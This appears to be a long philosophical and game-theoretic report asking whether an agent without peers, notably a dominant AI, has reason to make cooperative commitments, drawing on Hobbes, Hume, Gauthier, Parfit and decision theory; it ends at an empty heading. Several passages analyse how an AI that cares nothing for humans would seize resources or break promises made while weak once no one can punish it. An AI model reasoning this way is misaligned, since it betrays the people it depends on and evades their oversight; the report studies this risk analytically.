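# Do agents without expected peers have reason to make cooperative commitments?

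## What a cooperative commitment is, and what it means to have no peers

An agent makes a cooperative commitment when it binds itself in advance to treat others well, even when harming them would benefit it. Game theorists and philosophers have several explanations of why a self-interested agent might do this. Nearly all of them depend on another party, such as a partner the agent will meet again or an observer who can predict what it will do. This report calls any such party a "peer", meaning an agent with enough power or insight to make one's own outcome depend on how one acts towards it or towards others. The wider term "counterpart" covers any other party to an interaction, however weak. The open question is how much of the usual case for cooperation still applies when an agent expects to have counterparts but no peers, or thinks that peers are improbable or very far away.

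Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, gives a simple version of the problem. An AI far more capable than any human wants zinc that humans own. It can pay the market price or take the zinc, and no government is strong enough to punish it. Thompson concludes that if the two sides deal with each other only once, the AI always steals, because taking the zinc is cheaper. Would the AI have any reason to bind itself beforehand to pay, if it could? An old answer is that it would not. In Thucydides' *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, Athenian envoys tell the people of Melos, a small island in their power, that right "is only in question between equals in power".

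### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual model of the temptation to harm a counterpart is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two arrested robbers whom a prosecutor tempts, separately, to confess. Without the story, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

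| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way (game theorists say it dominates), and the same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 2 by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player only has to know its own payoffs for this argument to work.

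The argument depends on the game being one-shot, meaning that there is no later round in which anyone could reward or punish what happened in this one. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred consecutive rounds, and the pair did not defect in every round. John Nash replied that this left open whether defection would be rational in a single play.

An intention to cooperate does little to help, because an agent can drop it at the moment of choice, and with these payoffs it always has a motive to do so. A commitment removes that option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two poachers. One is to drive an antelope towards the other, who waits with a gun and a truck and has promised to share the proceeds. Once he has the animal, he has no reason to keep his promise, so his partner has no reason to join the hunt. If she first fits the truck with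 an alarm that only she can switch off, she can believe his promise. The alarm benefits him too, because without it she wouldn't hunt. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online companion to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a deal with no such safeguard. A young AI that humans could still shut down offers them a share of the future in return for being allowed to grow. If it places no value on keeping its word, nothing holds it to the offer once it is strong.

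What an agent commits to also matters. If A binds itself to cooperate whatever B does, B takes 3 rather than 2, and A gets 0, less than the 1 it would get without a commitment. Some decision theorists call such an agent a cooperate-rock. If A instead visibly binds itself to copy B's move, B gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates and A gets 2 instead of 1. A gains only because the commitment changes B's behaviour. If B couldn't see the commitment or act on it, A would have given up an option and gained nothing.

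In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Thompson's zinc case resembles one but lacks this feature. With the same payoffs, the AI gets 3 by taking the zinc and 2 by paying for it, and the humans have no move that would reduce its payoff to 1. The AI has no bad joint outcome to avoid, so at this point it would gain nothing from a commitment.

### Newcomb's problem and the decision theories

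Prediction might change this. If someone has predicted an agent's choice and set the rewards accordingly, being the kind of agent that holds back could benefit the agent even in a one-shot game. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this gives the agent a reason to hold back when it chooses, in the debate over Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

In the version in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026), a predictor examines a participant and then prepares two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the participant to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the participant to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the participant starts to deliberate, and the participant knows how often the predictor is right.

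Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected payoff given that the agent performs it, which is roughly the act that would be the best news. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right. Taking one box is worth R × 1,000,000, and taking both is worth 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. Calculated this way, taking one box has the higher expected payoff only if R is above 0.5005. This threshold is low because one prize is a thousand times the other. If it were only ten times the other, the threshold would be 0.55.

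Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is already full or empty, and taking the other box as well adds $1,000 in either case. A causal reasoner therefore takes both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

The question remains unsettled after fifty-seven years of argument. Nozick favoured taking both boxes, and supposed that everyone would agree with him if the predictor were only 60% accurate. Neal thinks many people would still take one box, but he too defends taking both in any version of the problem that someone could stage with present technology. He makes an exception for a predictor that simulates the participant's thoughts, because the participant then cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and the simulation's choice causes the box to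 be full or empty.

The same arithmetic applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose B's move matches A's with probability q, perhaps because the two think alike. If A treats its own move as evidence of B's, cooperating is worth 2q to A, and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q. Cooperating is therefore worth more when q is above 0.75. This threshold is much higher than Newcomb's 50.05%, so the Newcomb figure is a poor guide to cases with more ordinary stakes. A causal reasoner defects at any value of q, even against a perfect psychological twin.

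Evidential reasoning can also prevent an agent from making a commitment that would benefit it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the traveller is in the city, paying has no good effects, and it isn't good news either, because she already knows that she is safe. Causal and evidential reasoners would both keep the money. Because they foresee this, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind.

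Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In the version on the LessWrong reference page *updateless decision theory*, the agent chooses a policy, which is a complete plan from possible observations to actions. It picks the policy that is best according to the beliefs it held before observing anything, and then keeps to it. If rescue is worth $1,000,000 and the driver misjudges honest and dishonest passengers equally rarely, 1% of the time, the policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000, or about $989,000, and the policy of not paying is worth about $10,000. The updateless traveller therefore pays, even though paying no longer gains her anything. In a stranger case, counterfactual mugging, the agent pays even though it knows that the reward will never come. Functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, is closely related. Its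 agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that a predictor may have modelled or a twin may share. The whole family is commonly called "logical decision theory".

An agent without peers may find nobody able to hold it to a contract. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it needs nobody, because if binding itself would have been rational, so is acting as though it had. Critics reject this inference. The review *On Functional Decision Theory* grants that when both boxes are transparent, people who leave the $1,000 behind usually end up richer, but it defends the standard view that leaving the money is irrational. A more conciliatory reading, in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, treats the dispute as being about something closer to cooperating with one's past self, rather than about decision theory.

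On either reading, somebody still has to respond to the policy. The driver in the desert is a peer because she can tell whether the traveller will pay, regardless of her physical strength. If she picked up everyone she met, the updateless traveller would also keep the $1,000.

### Four ways of having no peers

"No expected peers" can describe an agent that is alone in the universe. On the standard theory, such an agent can never be worse off for having more options, because it can ignore the ones it does not want (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). It therefore gains nothing by restricting its future choices, unless it distrusts its later self. Being alone is different from reasoning as if one were alone, though. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI built to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback, with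 no other actors adapting to it, is unlikely to be cooperative. Such a system might fail to recognize excellent reasons it has to cooperate.

More often the phrase describes an agent surrounded by weaker parties. Thompson extends the zinc case to an AI that humans can neither punish nor flee, in a relationship that continues indefinitely. If the AI takes everything, people lose the incentive to produce, and it can seize less later. Suppose, for illustration, that it can either seize 10 units this year and 2 in every later year, or tax 6 units every year. Taxing is at least as good for the AI if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. In general, the discount factor must be at least (S − T)/(S − s), where S is the first haul, T the yearly tax and s the yearly haul after that. A patient AI therefore restrains itself without any commitment. Thompson also suggests that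 the AI might gain by committing to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, if people responded by producing more.

This is a reason for restraint towards the weak, but it depends on the leverage they still have. The humans make something the AI wants, and they make less of it when the AI treats them badly, so in a small way they are its peers. They would have no such leverage over an AI that can mine its own zinc. Thompson allows for a self-sufficient AI and proposes that humans might pay it to limit the damage it does, but it is hard to see what they could pay with if it needs nothing they have.

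An agent with no equal now may also meet one later. *It’s a ‘superrational’ extension of the proven optimality of cooperation*, an essay from the LessWrong community, argues that in an open world there is always some risk of meeting a stronger party, so treating weaker agents well is a kind of insurance. This helps the agent only if the stronger party arrives, learns how the agent behaved, and rewards kindness to the weak rather than something else. These are ordinary matters of cause and effect, so a causal decision theorist can weigh them like any other risk.

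That is not true when equals exist but the agent will never meet them, for instance because they live too far away for any signal to pass. Reputation and punishment are then impossible. But distant agents may still resemble this one or predict it, and some writers think this is enough for acausal trade, an exchange between parties who never communicate and who each act on a prediction of the other. A causal decision theorist sees no reason here to make a cooperative commitment, however many such agents there are, because nothing the agent does can affect what they do. Whether the argument from acausal trade can work therefore depends on how Newcomb's problem is resolved, which matters little to the argument from a later meeting.

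An actual agent would seldom know which of these situations it was in. It would assign a probability to each, and would weight an argument that applies to only one of them by that situation's probability.

### Committing, cooperating and caring

A cooperative commitment, as the term is used here, binds an agent to treat others well. Not all commitments do this, so a reason to commit need not be a reason to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on game theory describes a landowner who wants his neighbour's plot and threatens to build a foul-smelling sewage plant beside it unless she sells. The plant would hurt him too, so the threat is empty until he signs a contract with local farmers that obliges him to build. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Collins explains in *Strategic moves and commitment* that a driver who tears out the steering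 wheel and throws it from the window has committed himself, and wins. Collins uses the word "commitment" only for unconditional moves like this one and calls conditional ones threats and promises, but a cooperative commitment can be of either kind.

The distinction matters most for a dominant AI, one that no human, state or other AI on Earth can resist or punish. An argument that such an AI would want the power to bind itself does not show whether it would use that power to reassure people or to frighten them. An agent can also cooperate without making any commitment. Thompson's patient tax collector does so, but would stop as soon as cooperation stopped being profitable.

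Caring about others for their own sake is a separate matter, because it changes the game. Payoffs in game theory already include everything a player cares about. Suppose A gives B's payoff a weight w next to its own. If B cooperates, A now gets 2 + 2w for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 3w for cooperating and 1 + w for defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases once w is above one half, so A has reason to cooperate without any prediction, reputation or binding. But A has to care about B's aims, and being unselfish is not enough. The Stanford entry describes two saints, one devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogotá. Neither is selfish, but an aid agency's funding rules put them in a prisoner's dilemma.

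If w is large enough, the zinc is also safe, because an AI that cares enough about its owners will pay for it even if they could never respond to a theft. Thompson's AI has w = 0, as does the paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI whose goal gives no weight to human welfare. Any reason the maximizer has to spare people must come from what someone else might do.

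## Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier on agents too strong to need others

Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* (1651) partly to show that people who care only about their own safety still have reason to keep their agreements. The hardest objection comes from a character he called the Foole, in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* (Standard Ebooks edition). The Foole admits that covenants exist, that people sometimes break them, and that we may call the breach injustice, but he doubts that injustice is always against reason. He argues that since each man is responsible for his own preservation, he may keep or break his word as it benefits him, and that breaking it benefits him most when the gain would let him ignore "the power of other men".

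The Foole's examples concern thrones. An heir who kills his father for the crown acts unjustly but becomes king. Hobbes cites the jurist Edward Coke, who says that under English law a traitor who is next in line still inherits the crown, and his attainder lapses the moment he does. The Foole is interested in someone who can end all dependence on other people with one last breach of faith, which is close to the position of an agent about to have no peers.

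### Hobbes's reply

According to Hobbes, two parties who exchange promises that nobody can enforce have made no valid covenant, so neither does wrong by backing out. The Foole's question therefore arises only when the other party has already performed, or when some power can compel performance. In *The Resurgence of the Foole*, Zenzinger models the case of prior performance as a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn. With the payoffs used earlier, once the other player has cooperated, the Foole gets 2 by cooperating or 3 by defecting, so he defects.

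Hobbes answers that the Foole overlooks the later consequences of breaking a covenant. In a war of everyone against everyone, no man can hope to survive by his own strength or wit, so he needs confederates. A man who breaks his covenants in effect declares that he thinks it reasonable to break them. A confederacy will admit and keep him only as long as its members misjudge him, and he cannot reasonably stake his life on their mistakes. Some covenant-breakers do get away with it, but Hobbes says that luck doesn't make their choice wise, because they had to judge it by what they could foresee. He argues similarly that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win the throne, and that if he does win it, he has taught others how to take it from him.

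On Zenzinger's reading, fear of exclusion changes the second player's preferences, so that he now prefers keeping the covenant to breaking it. The reply therefore depends on the odds and stakes of a breach. Suppose a successful breach is worth 3, keeping the covenant 2, and a failed breach 0. If *s* is the chance that a breach succeeds, breaking the covenant is better when 3*s* is greater than 2, so *s* has to be above two thirds. If a failed breach means death, valued at −100, *s* has to be above 99%, and few people in Hobbes's state of war could be that confident.

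An agent that needs no confederates can deny Hobbes's premise that nobody survives alone. Hobbes bases that premise on a rough natural equality. He writes earlier in *Leviathan* that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Neither plots nor alliances work against a dominant agent, by definition. Exclusion and exposure then do it no harm, so it has no need to hide what it did. Its chance of success is close to 1, and nobody is left who could follow its example.

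Hobbes's ninth law of nature requires each man to acknowledge others as his equals. He says this holds even if nature has made men unequal, because people who think themselves equal will not make peace on any other terms. But their refusal to make peace matters only to someone they can hurt by fighting.

Hobbes's reply still applies to agents that are gaining strength. A rebel who needs help has good reason to keep his commitments to his helpers until a breach would make their help unnecessary. Whether he should breach then depends on how well he can judge *s*. Hobbes thought that no one could reasonably judge it high enough, which is plausible for seventeenth-century rebels. But an agent that can wait until *s* is above 99% can accept his reasoning and still breach.

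### Irresistible power and Hume's weaker creatures

Hobbes drew the consequence himself, though he applied it to God. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, a later chapter of *Leviathan*, he argues that God's right to rule and afflict people comes from His irresistible power, not from any gratitude they owe Him for creating them. By nature every man had a right to rule all the others, but none could enforce it, so for safety they gave it up and set up a sovereign by consent. A man whom nobody could resist would have had no reason not to rule and defend himself and everyone else at his own discretion. In Hobbes's reading of the Book of Job, Job's friends argue that he must have sinned to suffer so much, but God justifies the suffering by pointing to His power.

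Hobbes's argument permits the irresistible ruler to harm others but gives him no motive to do so, and Hobbes imagines him defending his subjects as well as ruling them. But the laws of nature that protect ordinary people from one another are rules for staying alive among equals, so they serve no purpose for a ruler who has no equals.

A century later, David Hume reached a similar result with a different theory in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume held that justice, by which he meant mainly respect for property and promises, comes entirely from its usefulness. He tested this by considering other circumstances. Nobody would have invented property if nature supplied everything without limit, and nobody would need promises if everyone loved his neighbours as himself. In a shipwreck or a famine, the rules give way to self-preservation. He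 then imagined a species living among us that is rational but so much weaker than we are, in body and mind, that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment.

Hume thinks the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but we would have no duties of justice towards them. They could own nothing against our will and would have to hand over whatever we wanted, with our "compassion and kindness the only check" on us. He does not call this arrangement a society, because a society needs some degree of equality.

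In the terms used earlier, Hume's humanity is a positive weight *w* on the other party's payoff. If sparing the creatures lowers our payoff by *c* and raises theirs by *b*, we spare them when *wb* is greater than *c*. At *w* = 0.01 we would take a little trouble to save them from agony, but would still take their land if we had much use for it. This fits his contrast between gentle usage and property quite well. It also means he assumes that the strong already have this sentiment, because if *w* were zero they would not use the creatures gently either.

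His own examples don't inspire much confidence in that sentiment. He says that our relation to animals is plainly of this kind, and that Europeans were tempted to imagine the same superiority over American Indians and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". So compassion failed where it was the only check. He is more hopeful about women, whom men in many nations had reduced to something like slavery. Men acting together are strong enough to keep up the tyranny, he says, but women can usually win some of them over and break up the confederacy. This works only against a group, since a single dominant agent has no partners who might change sides.

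Hume also imagines a human race in which each person could survive and reproduce without help and had no dealings with anyone else. He says that someone so solitary would be as incapable of justice as of conversation, and would put himself before every other being whenever he could.

Hume's treatment of the weaker creatures has a gap. He says that rules of property would be useless in their case because the exercise of such firmly established power never causes any inconvenience, but it would be very inconvenient for the creatures. If justice exists for the good of the public, and the public includes them, then rules protecting their possessions would be useful. Revising Hume's theory this way would give the weak much stronger protection, but the revised theory would motivate only an agent that already cared about the good of a public wider than itself.

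### Constrained maximization

Hobbes usually relies on a sovereign to punish people who break their promises. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to do without a sovereign by showing that agents with no concern for each other would have reason to keep their agreements even when nobody could force them to. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, describes this as an attempt to give the Foole a moral answer where Hobbes had given a political one. An agent that nobody can punish would need a moral answer, because the political one depends on punishment.

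According to Zenzinger, Gauthier objects that Hobbes ties reason too closely to the benefit of each act. A man who keeps his covenant because he fears the sovereign or expulsion is doing what benefits him, and he will break his word if the threat is removed. In Gauthier's view, Hobbes should have said that keeping a covenant can be rational even when it doesn't benefit the agent, provided that being *disposed* to keep covenants does.

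Gauthier therefore compares a straightforward maximizer, who always takes the act with the highest expected payoff, with a constrained maximizer, who is willing to do her part in a joint plan under certain conditions (quoted in full in Mintoff 1993, *Rational Intention, Rational Action*). The plan, if everyone followed it, must give her at least what she would get if everyone acted individually. It must also come close to what she would get from a fair bargain, which Gauthier defines as one that makes the largest proportional concession by any party as small as possible. Finally, given how likely she thinks the others are to do their parts, she must expect to do better by doing hers than she would if nobody cooperated.

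In the standard prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, a constrained maximizer cooperates when she thinks the other player is more likely than not to cooperate. Unlike a cooperate-rock, which always cooperates, she defects when she thinks cooperation is less likely. She also differs from a far-sighted egoist, who cooperates to protect his reputation. If the other player has already cooperated and no later meeting will follow, the egoist defects and gets 3, while the constrained maximizer cooperates and gets 2.

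Being a constrained maximizer benefits an agent only if others can tell that it is one. If everyone's disposition were perfectly visible, constrained maximizers would cooperate with each other and refuse everyone else, and nobody could do better by being a straightforward maximizer. But Parfit pointed out to Gauthier that people are not transparent. Gauthier replied that they are at least "translucent", meaning that others can guess their dispositions with better than chance accuracy. His calculation takes the accuracy of these guesses as given, and how an agent might prove its disposition to a sceptical partner is a separate problem.

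### When the constraint pays

In this model, exploiting someone has a payoff of 1 and being exploited has a payoff of 0. Mutual non-cooperation is worth *u′* and mutual cooperation is worth *u″*, where 0 < *u′* < *u″* < 1. A share *r* of the agents one meets are constrained maximizers. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise each gets *u′*. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, there is a probability *q* that she fails to recognize what he is and he exploits her. Otherwise both get *u′*.

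A constrained maximizer starts from *u′*, gains from the partners she recognizes and loses to those who fool her. Her expected payoff is

*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

A straightforward maximizer also starts from *u′*, and gains only from the constrained maximizers he fools. His expected payoff is

*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

Subtracting one from the other and dividing by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition. The constraint pays when

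*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*)).

The ratio *p*/*q* measures how much better constrained maximizers are at finding each other than their exploiters are at fooling them. On the right-hand side, only the last term depends on *r*, and it grows without limit as *r* falls. Uzan-Milofsky explains that cooperators can each withstand some losses to cheats when there are many of them, but have to recognize each other with hardly any mistakes when there are few.

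If *u′* is one third and *u″* is two thirds, the right-hand side equals 1 + 1/*r*. The table shows what that requires. Its last two columns are for the case where constrained maximizers always recognize each other (*p* = 1).

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | Chance of exploitation (*q*) must be below | Gain per meeting if *q* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 33% | 0.167 |
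| 0.1 | 11 | 9.1% | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.99% | 0.0033 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,001 | 0.0001% | 0.00000033 |

Suppose a constrained maximizer recognizes others like her 90% of the time and is fooled by a cheat 5% of the time, so that *p*/*q* is 18. She does better than a straightforward maximizer if more than one in seventeen of the agents she meets are like her, but worse if only one in a hundred are.

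The result changes when *q* is zero, because nobody can exploit her. The constraint then never lowers her payoff, and her advantage is *rp*(*u″* − *u′*), which is never negative. A very strong agent might be in this position, because a weaker party that tried to cheat it would fail. It could safely be disposed to cooperate with trustworthy equals in case it ever met one. But the gain shrinks in proportion to *r*, and any fixed loss of utility from acquiring or keeping the disposition would soon exceed it. At *r* = 0.01, a loss of 0.004 per meeting already outweighs the gain.

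The share *r* measures how common like-minded agents are among those the agent meets, not how likely it is to meet anyone. If the agent has only one chance in a thousand of ever meeting an equal, the expected gains and losses both fall by a factor of a thousand, and the threshold for *p*/*q* doesn't change. With *r* at one half and no exploitation, the disposition is still worth having, but its total expected value is about 0.00017, a thousandth of the figure in the table.

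The calculation so far has assumed that everyone is equally strong. A stronger agent does better in conflict, so it has a higher *u′*, the payoff when nobody cooperates, and less to gain from peace. If *u″* stays at two thirds and *u′* rises from one third to 0.6, with half the population constrained, the threshold rises from 3 to 15. When *u′* reaches *u″*, there is nothing to gain from cooperating, and the condition cannot hold for any *p*, *q* or *r*. Thompson's AI is past that point, since it gets more by taking the zinc than by paying for it. Even if the humans were all perfectly trustworthy and the AI could easily recognize this, that would give it no reason to deal with them.

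For the same reason, becoming a constrained maximizer in order to cooperate with rare equals would not make an agent kind to the weak. By Gauthier's definition, a constrained maximizer cooperates only where it expects to do better than it would without cooperation. It would therefore treat humans who had nothing to offer and no means of resistance just as a straightforward maximizer would, and an equal who inspected it would find this consistent with constrained maximization.

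The derivation also takes the population as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's argument works at most for a single newcomer who joins a population of simple rule-followers, and fails when the others are also choosing rationally. A newly dominant agent among humans with settled habits resembles that newcomer, but the humans can offer it no gain. The equals it might later meet would be making the same choice as it is, so it cannot treat *r* as a known fact about them.

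Gauthier's argument also requires that constrained maximizers can exclude people they distrust, a requirement Uzan-Milofsky thinks he neglects. She asks how anyone would keep a known cheat from using a road or a lighthouse, and what it would cost. She suspects that a system of exclusion would replace Hobbes's system of enforcement. The problem is worse with a dominant agent, because nobody could exclude it from anything.

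### Does a useful disposition make each act rational?

Gauthier's argument has a second step, which matters even if the inequality holds. He argues that if it pays to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when the act is bad for the agent. Derek Parfit, who also devised the case of the traveller dying in the desert, rejected this inference for many years. His fullest reply is *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*.

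Parfit imagines sharing a desert island with a man who keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless Parfit obeys him. Each can see the other's dispositions. Parfit can protect himself only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so it is rational for him to become such a person, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit gives him a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for Parfit to refuse, even though he knows he will die as a result.

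Gauthier at first accepted this. Later he said that an agent need not stick to a disposition once it knows that acquiring the disposition made its life go worse. Parfit then changed the story so that ignoring threats had once saved the agent's life and a rescue party had just landed on the beach. The disposition had been good for the agent on the whole, so the revised view still required him to ignore a threat over a coconut and die. Parfit concluded that Gauthier would have to revise his view again, and say that acting on a disposition is rational only while *having* it is still in one's interests.

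Trustworthiness helps an agent while it is negotiating, because others will then deal with it, but it may no longer help once they have done their part. If the agent has no other deal in prospect and can break its promise safely, it would do better to lose the disposition, even if only for long enough to break the promise. An agent that was honest while it depended on others, and has since become dominant, is permanently in this situation. The disposition may have helped it greatly on the way up, but on the view that Parfit forces Gauthier to adopt, that gives it no reason to keep its word now.

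Another of Gauthier's replies, from his writing on nuclear deterrence, is that if a policy is rational, the actions it requires cannot be irrational. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the disposition, and that the acts that follow from it are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". In his example, a robber threatens to kill Parfit's children unless Parfit opens his safe. It would be rational for Parfit to take a drug that made him temporarily insane, since the robber would then see that threats were pointless, but it would not follow that the mad things Parfit did under the drug were rational.

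Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they believed his theory of rationality rather than the ordinary one. Parfit grants this might be so, but says that a useful belief can be false. This seems right, and it leaves Gauthier with a weaker result than he wanted. He may have shown why an agent should make itself trustworthy, but whether the agent then behaves well depends on whether its disposition to be trustworthy holds.

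MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks what such a disposition could be. It might be a mechanism that forces the agent to cooperate whatever it wants at the time. The agent would then cooperate reliably, but it is hard to call this a free and rational choice, and an agent that found a way to switch the mechanism off would have every reason to do so. Or the disposition might be a change in what the agent wants, so that it now prefers to cooperate, as an end in itself, with others who share that preference. Cooperating is then rational in the ordinary way, but the agent is no longer constraining itself, because it is doing what it most wants.

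MacIntosh favours the change of preferences, which is much the better version for an agent that may outgrow its partners. An agent that values keeping its word has no motive to stop valuing it when it becomes strong, whereas an agent held by a mechanism has a growing motive to remove the mechanism. But the preference MacIntosh describes is only for cooperating with agents that share it, so any benefit to people who lack it, or who cannot show that they have it, would be accidental. The agent also has to acquire this preference before it becomes dominant, because after that it has no partners to win over and so no reason of Gauthier's kind to change what it wants.

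### Moral standing and power

Many critics of Gauthier would accept his reasoning about cooperation but refuse to call the result morality. If people have claims on us only because we benefit from cooperating with them, their moral standing depends on what they can offer. Someone who produces a little is protected only until a stronger neighbour can gain slightly more by using him in some other way, and someone who produces nothing has no protection. A person good at detecting liars would also have stronger claims than a trusting one, and a good enough liar would owe nothing to anybody.

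In *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), Allen Buchanan made a related case against theories on which only those who can contribute to a cooperative scheme have rights of justice. He defends the view that at least some rights depend on features of the person who holds them, such as needs, whatever that person can do for others. Buchanan has also argued that people's ability to contribute depends on which scheme others have chosen. Someone who cannot read can contribute fully in one economy and hardly at all in another. If so, then on the theories he criticizes, a party strong enough to choose the scheme can also decide who has standing. A dominant AI could remove the basis of any human claim against it by building an economy in which human work was useless.

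Gauthier accepts much of this. He says in *Morals by Agreement* that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality founded on mutual benefit. He thinks that we may well care about them, but that a theory which starts from agents without such care cannot guarantee that we will. Other contractarians change the contract. T. M. Scanlon uses his to explain only one part of morality, so our reasons not to torment an animal can come from elsewhere. John Rawls has the parties choose principles without knowing who they will be, which gives them reason to protect whoever turns out to be weak. These changes protect the weak better in theory, but they assume that the strong party has other moral reasons or is willing to reason as if it did not know its own strength. Gauthier was trying to assume neither.

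Gauthier does have one restraint that applies before any bargain, a proviso he adapts from John Locke. Nobody may improve his position by worsening another's, except to avoid worsening his own. A person's position is worsened if he fares worse than he would have in the other's absence. The zinc owners would have been better off had the AI never existed, so the theft violates the proviso. In one of Gauthier's examples, an upstream fisherman dumps waste in the river and spoils the catch of another fisherman downstream. Gauthier says the upstream man has no right to pollute and should pay for the damage or dispose of his waste in some other way.

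Uzan-Milofsky asks why the upstream fisherman would agree to that when he could just as well let the downstream fisherman pay him to stop. Gauthier answers that the victims of past coercion would have no reason to keep an agreement that built on it, so anyone who wants a stable agreement has to give up the gains of coercion first. She thinks this builds impartiality into Gauthier's definition of a rational bargainer, when he had set out to derive it. Even if his answer works for the two fishermen, it works because the upstream man wants something he can get only with the downstream man's willing cooperation.

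The objections about standing and Parfit's objection have different consequences for an agent deciding what to do. Parfit's objection, if correct, means that even a well-chosen commitment may give the agent no reason to act on it once circumstances have changed. If Buchanan is right, an agent that followed Gauthier would be treating people unjustly, but a straightforward maximizer could accept all of Buchanan's argument and still take the zinc.

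## Reputation when later encounters are uncertain

Hobbes warned the Foole that nobody will later join a man who breaks his covenants. Game theorists have since worked out how likely and how valuable those later dealings must be to give an agent a reason to keep its commitments. In their results, this reason is strong for an agent that will certainly keep meeting others who can affect it, but it weakens quickly once those meetings become doubtful.

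### Permanent retaliation

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection, which were 3, 2 and 1 in the earlier table. Let δ be the continuation probability (the chance that another round follows the present one) times the players' discount factor. If another round is 90% likely and each player values its payoffs at 80% of the present round's, δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

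A player who cooperates throughout can expect R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T at once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, δ must be at least 0.5. Planning to defect later doesn't help, because the player will face the same comparison then. The same formula gave the threshold for Thompson's patient tax collector, with the first haul, the yearly tax and the later hauls in place of T, R and P.

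Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but not certain, because permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, prove a more general version of the result, in which players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to some equilibrium of the single round if the continuation probability is high enough. The players also have to look more than one round ahead. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that agents that only predict the next move and respond to it settle into an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

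The requirement that all the players prefer the cooperative outcome is what rules out a dominant agent. Let m be the lowest payoff per round that the weaker side can hold the stronger side to, using any punishment it likes. The stronger side has reason to cooperate only if R is at least (1 − δ)T + δm. If m is as high as R, the right-hand side is a mixture of something better than R and something at least as good as R. It is therefore greater than R for every δ below 1, and no amount of repetition is enough. With T at 3 and R at 2, the threshold rises as the weaker side loses its power to punish:

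| Worst payoff the weaker side can impose (m) | Smallest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1.9 | 0.91 |
| 2 or more | none |

In the zinc case m is 3, so the AI would gain no reason to pay the people it deals with even if it dealt with them every day for a million years. A recurring counterpart is a peer only if it can affect the agent when they meet again.

### Reputations built on newcomers

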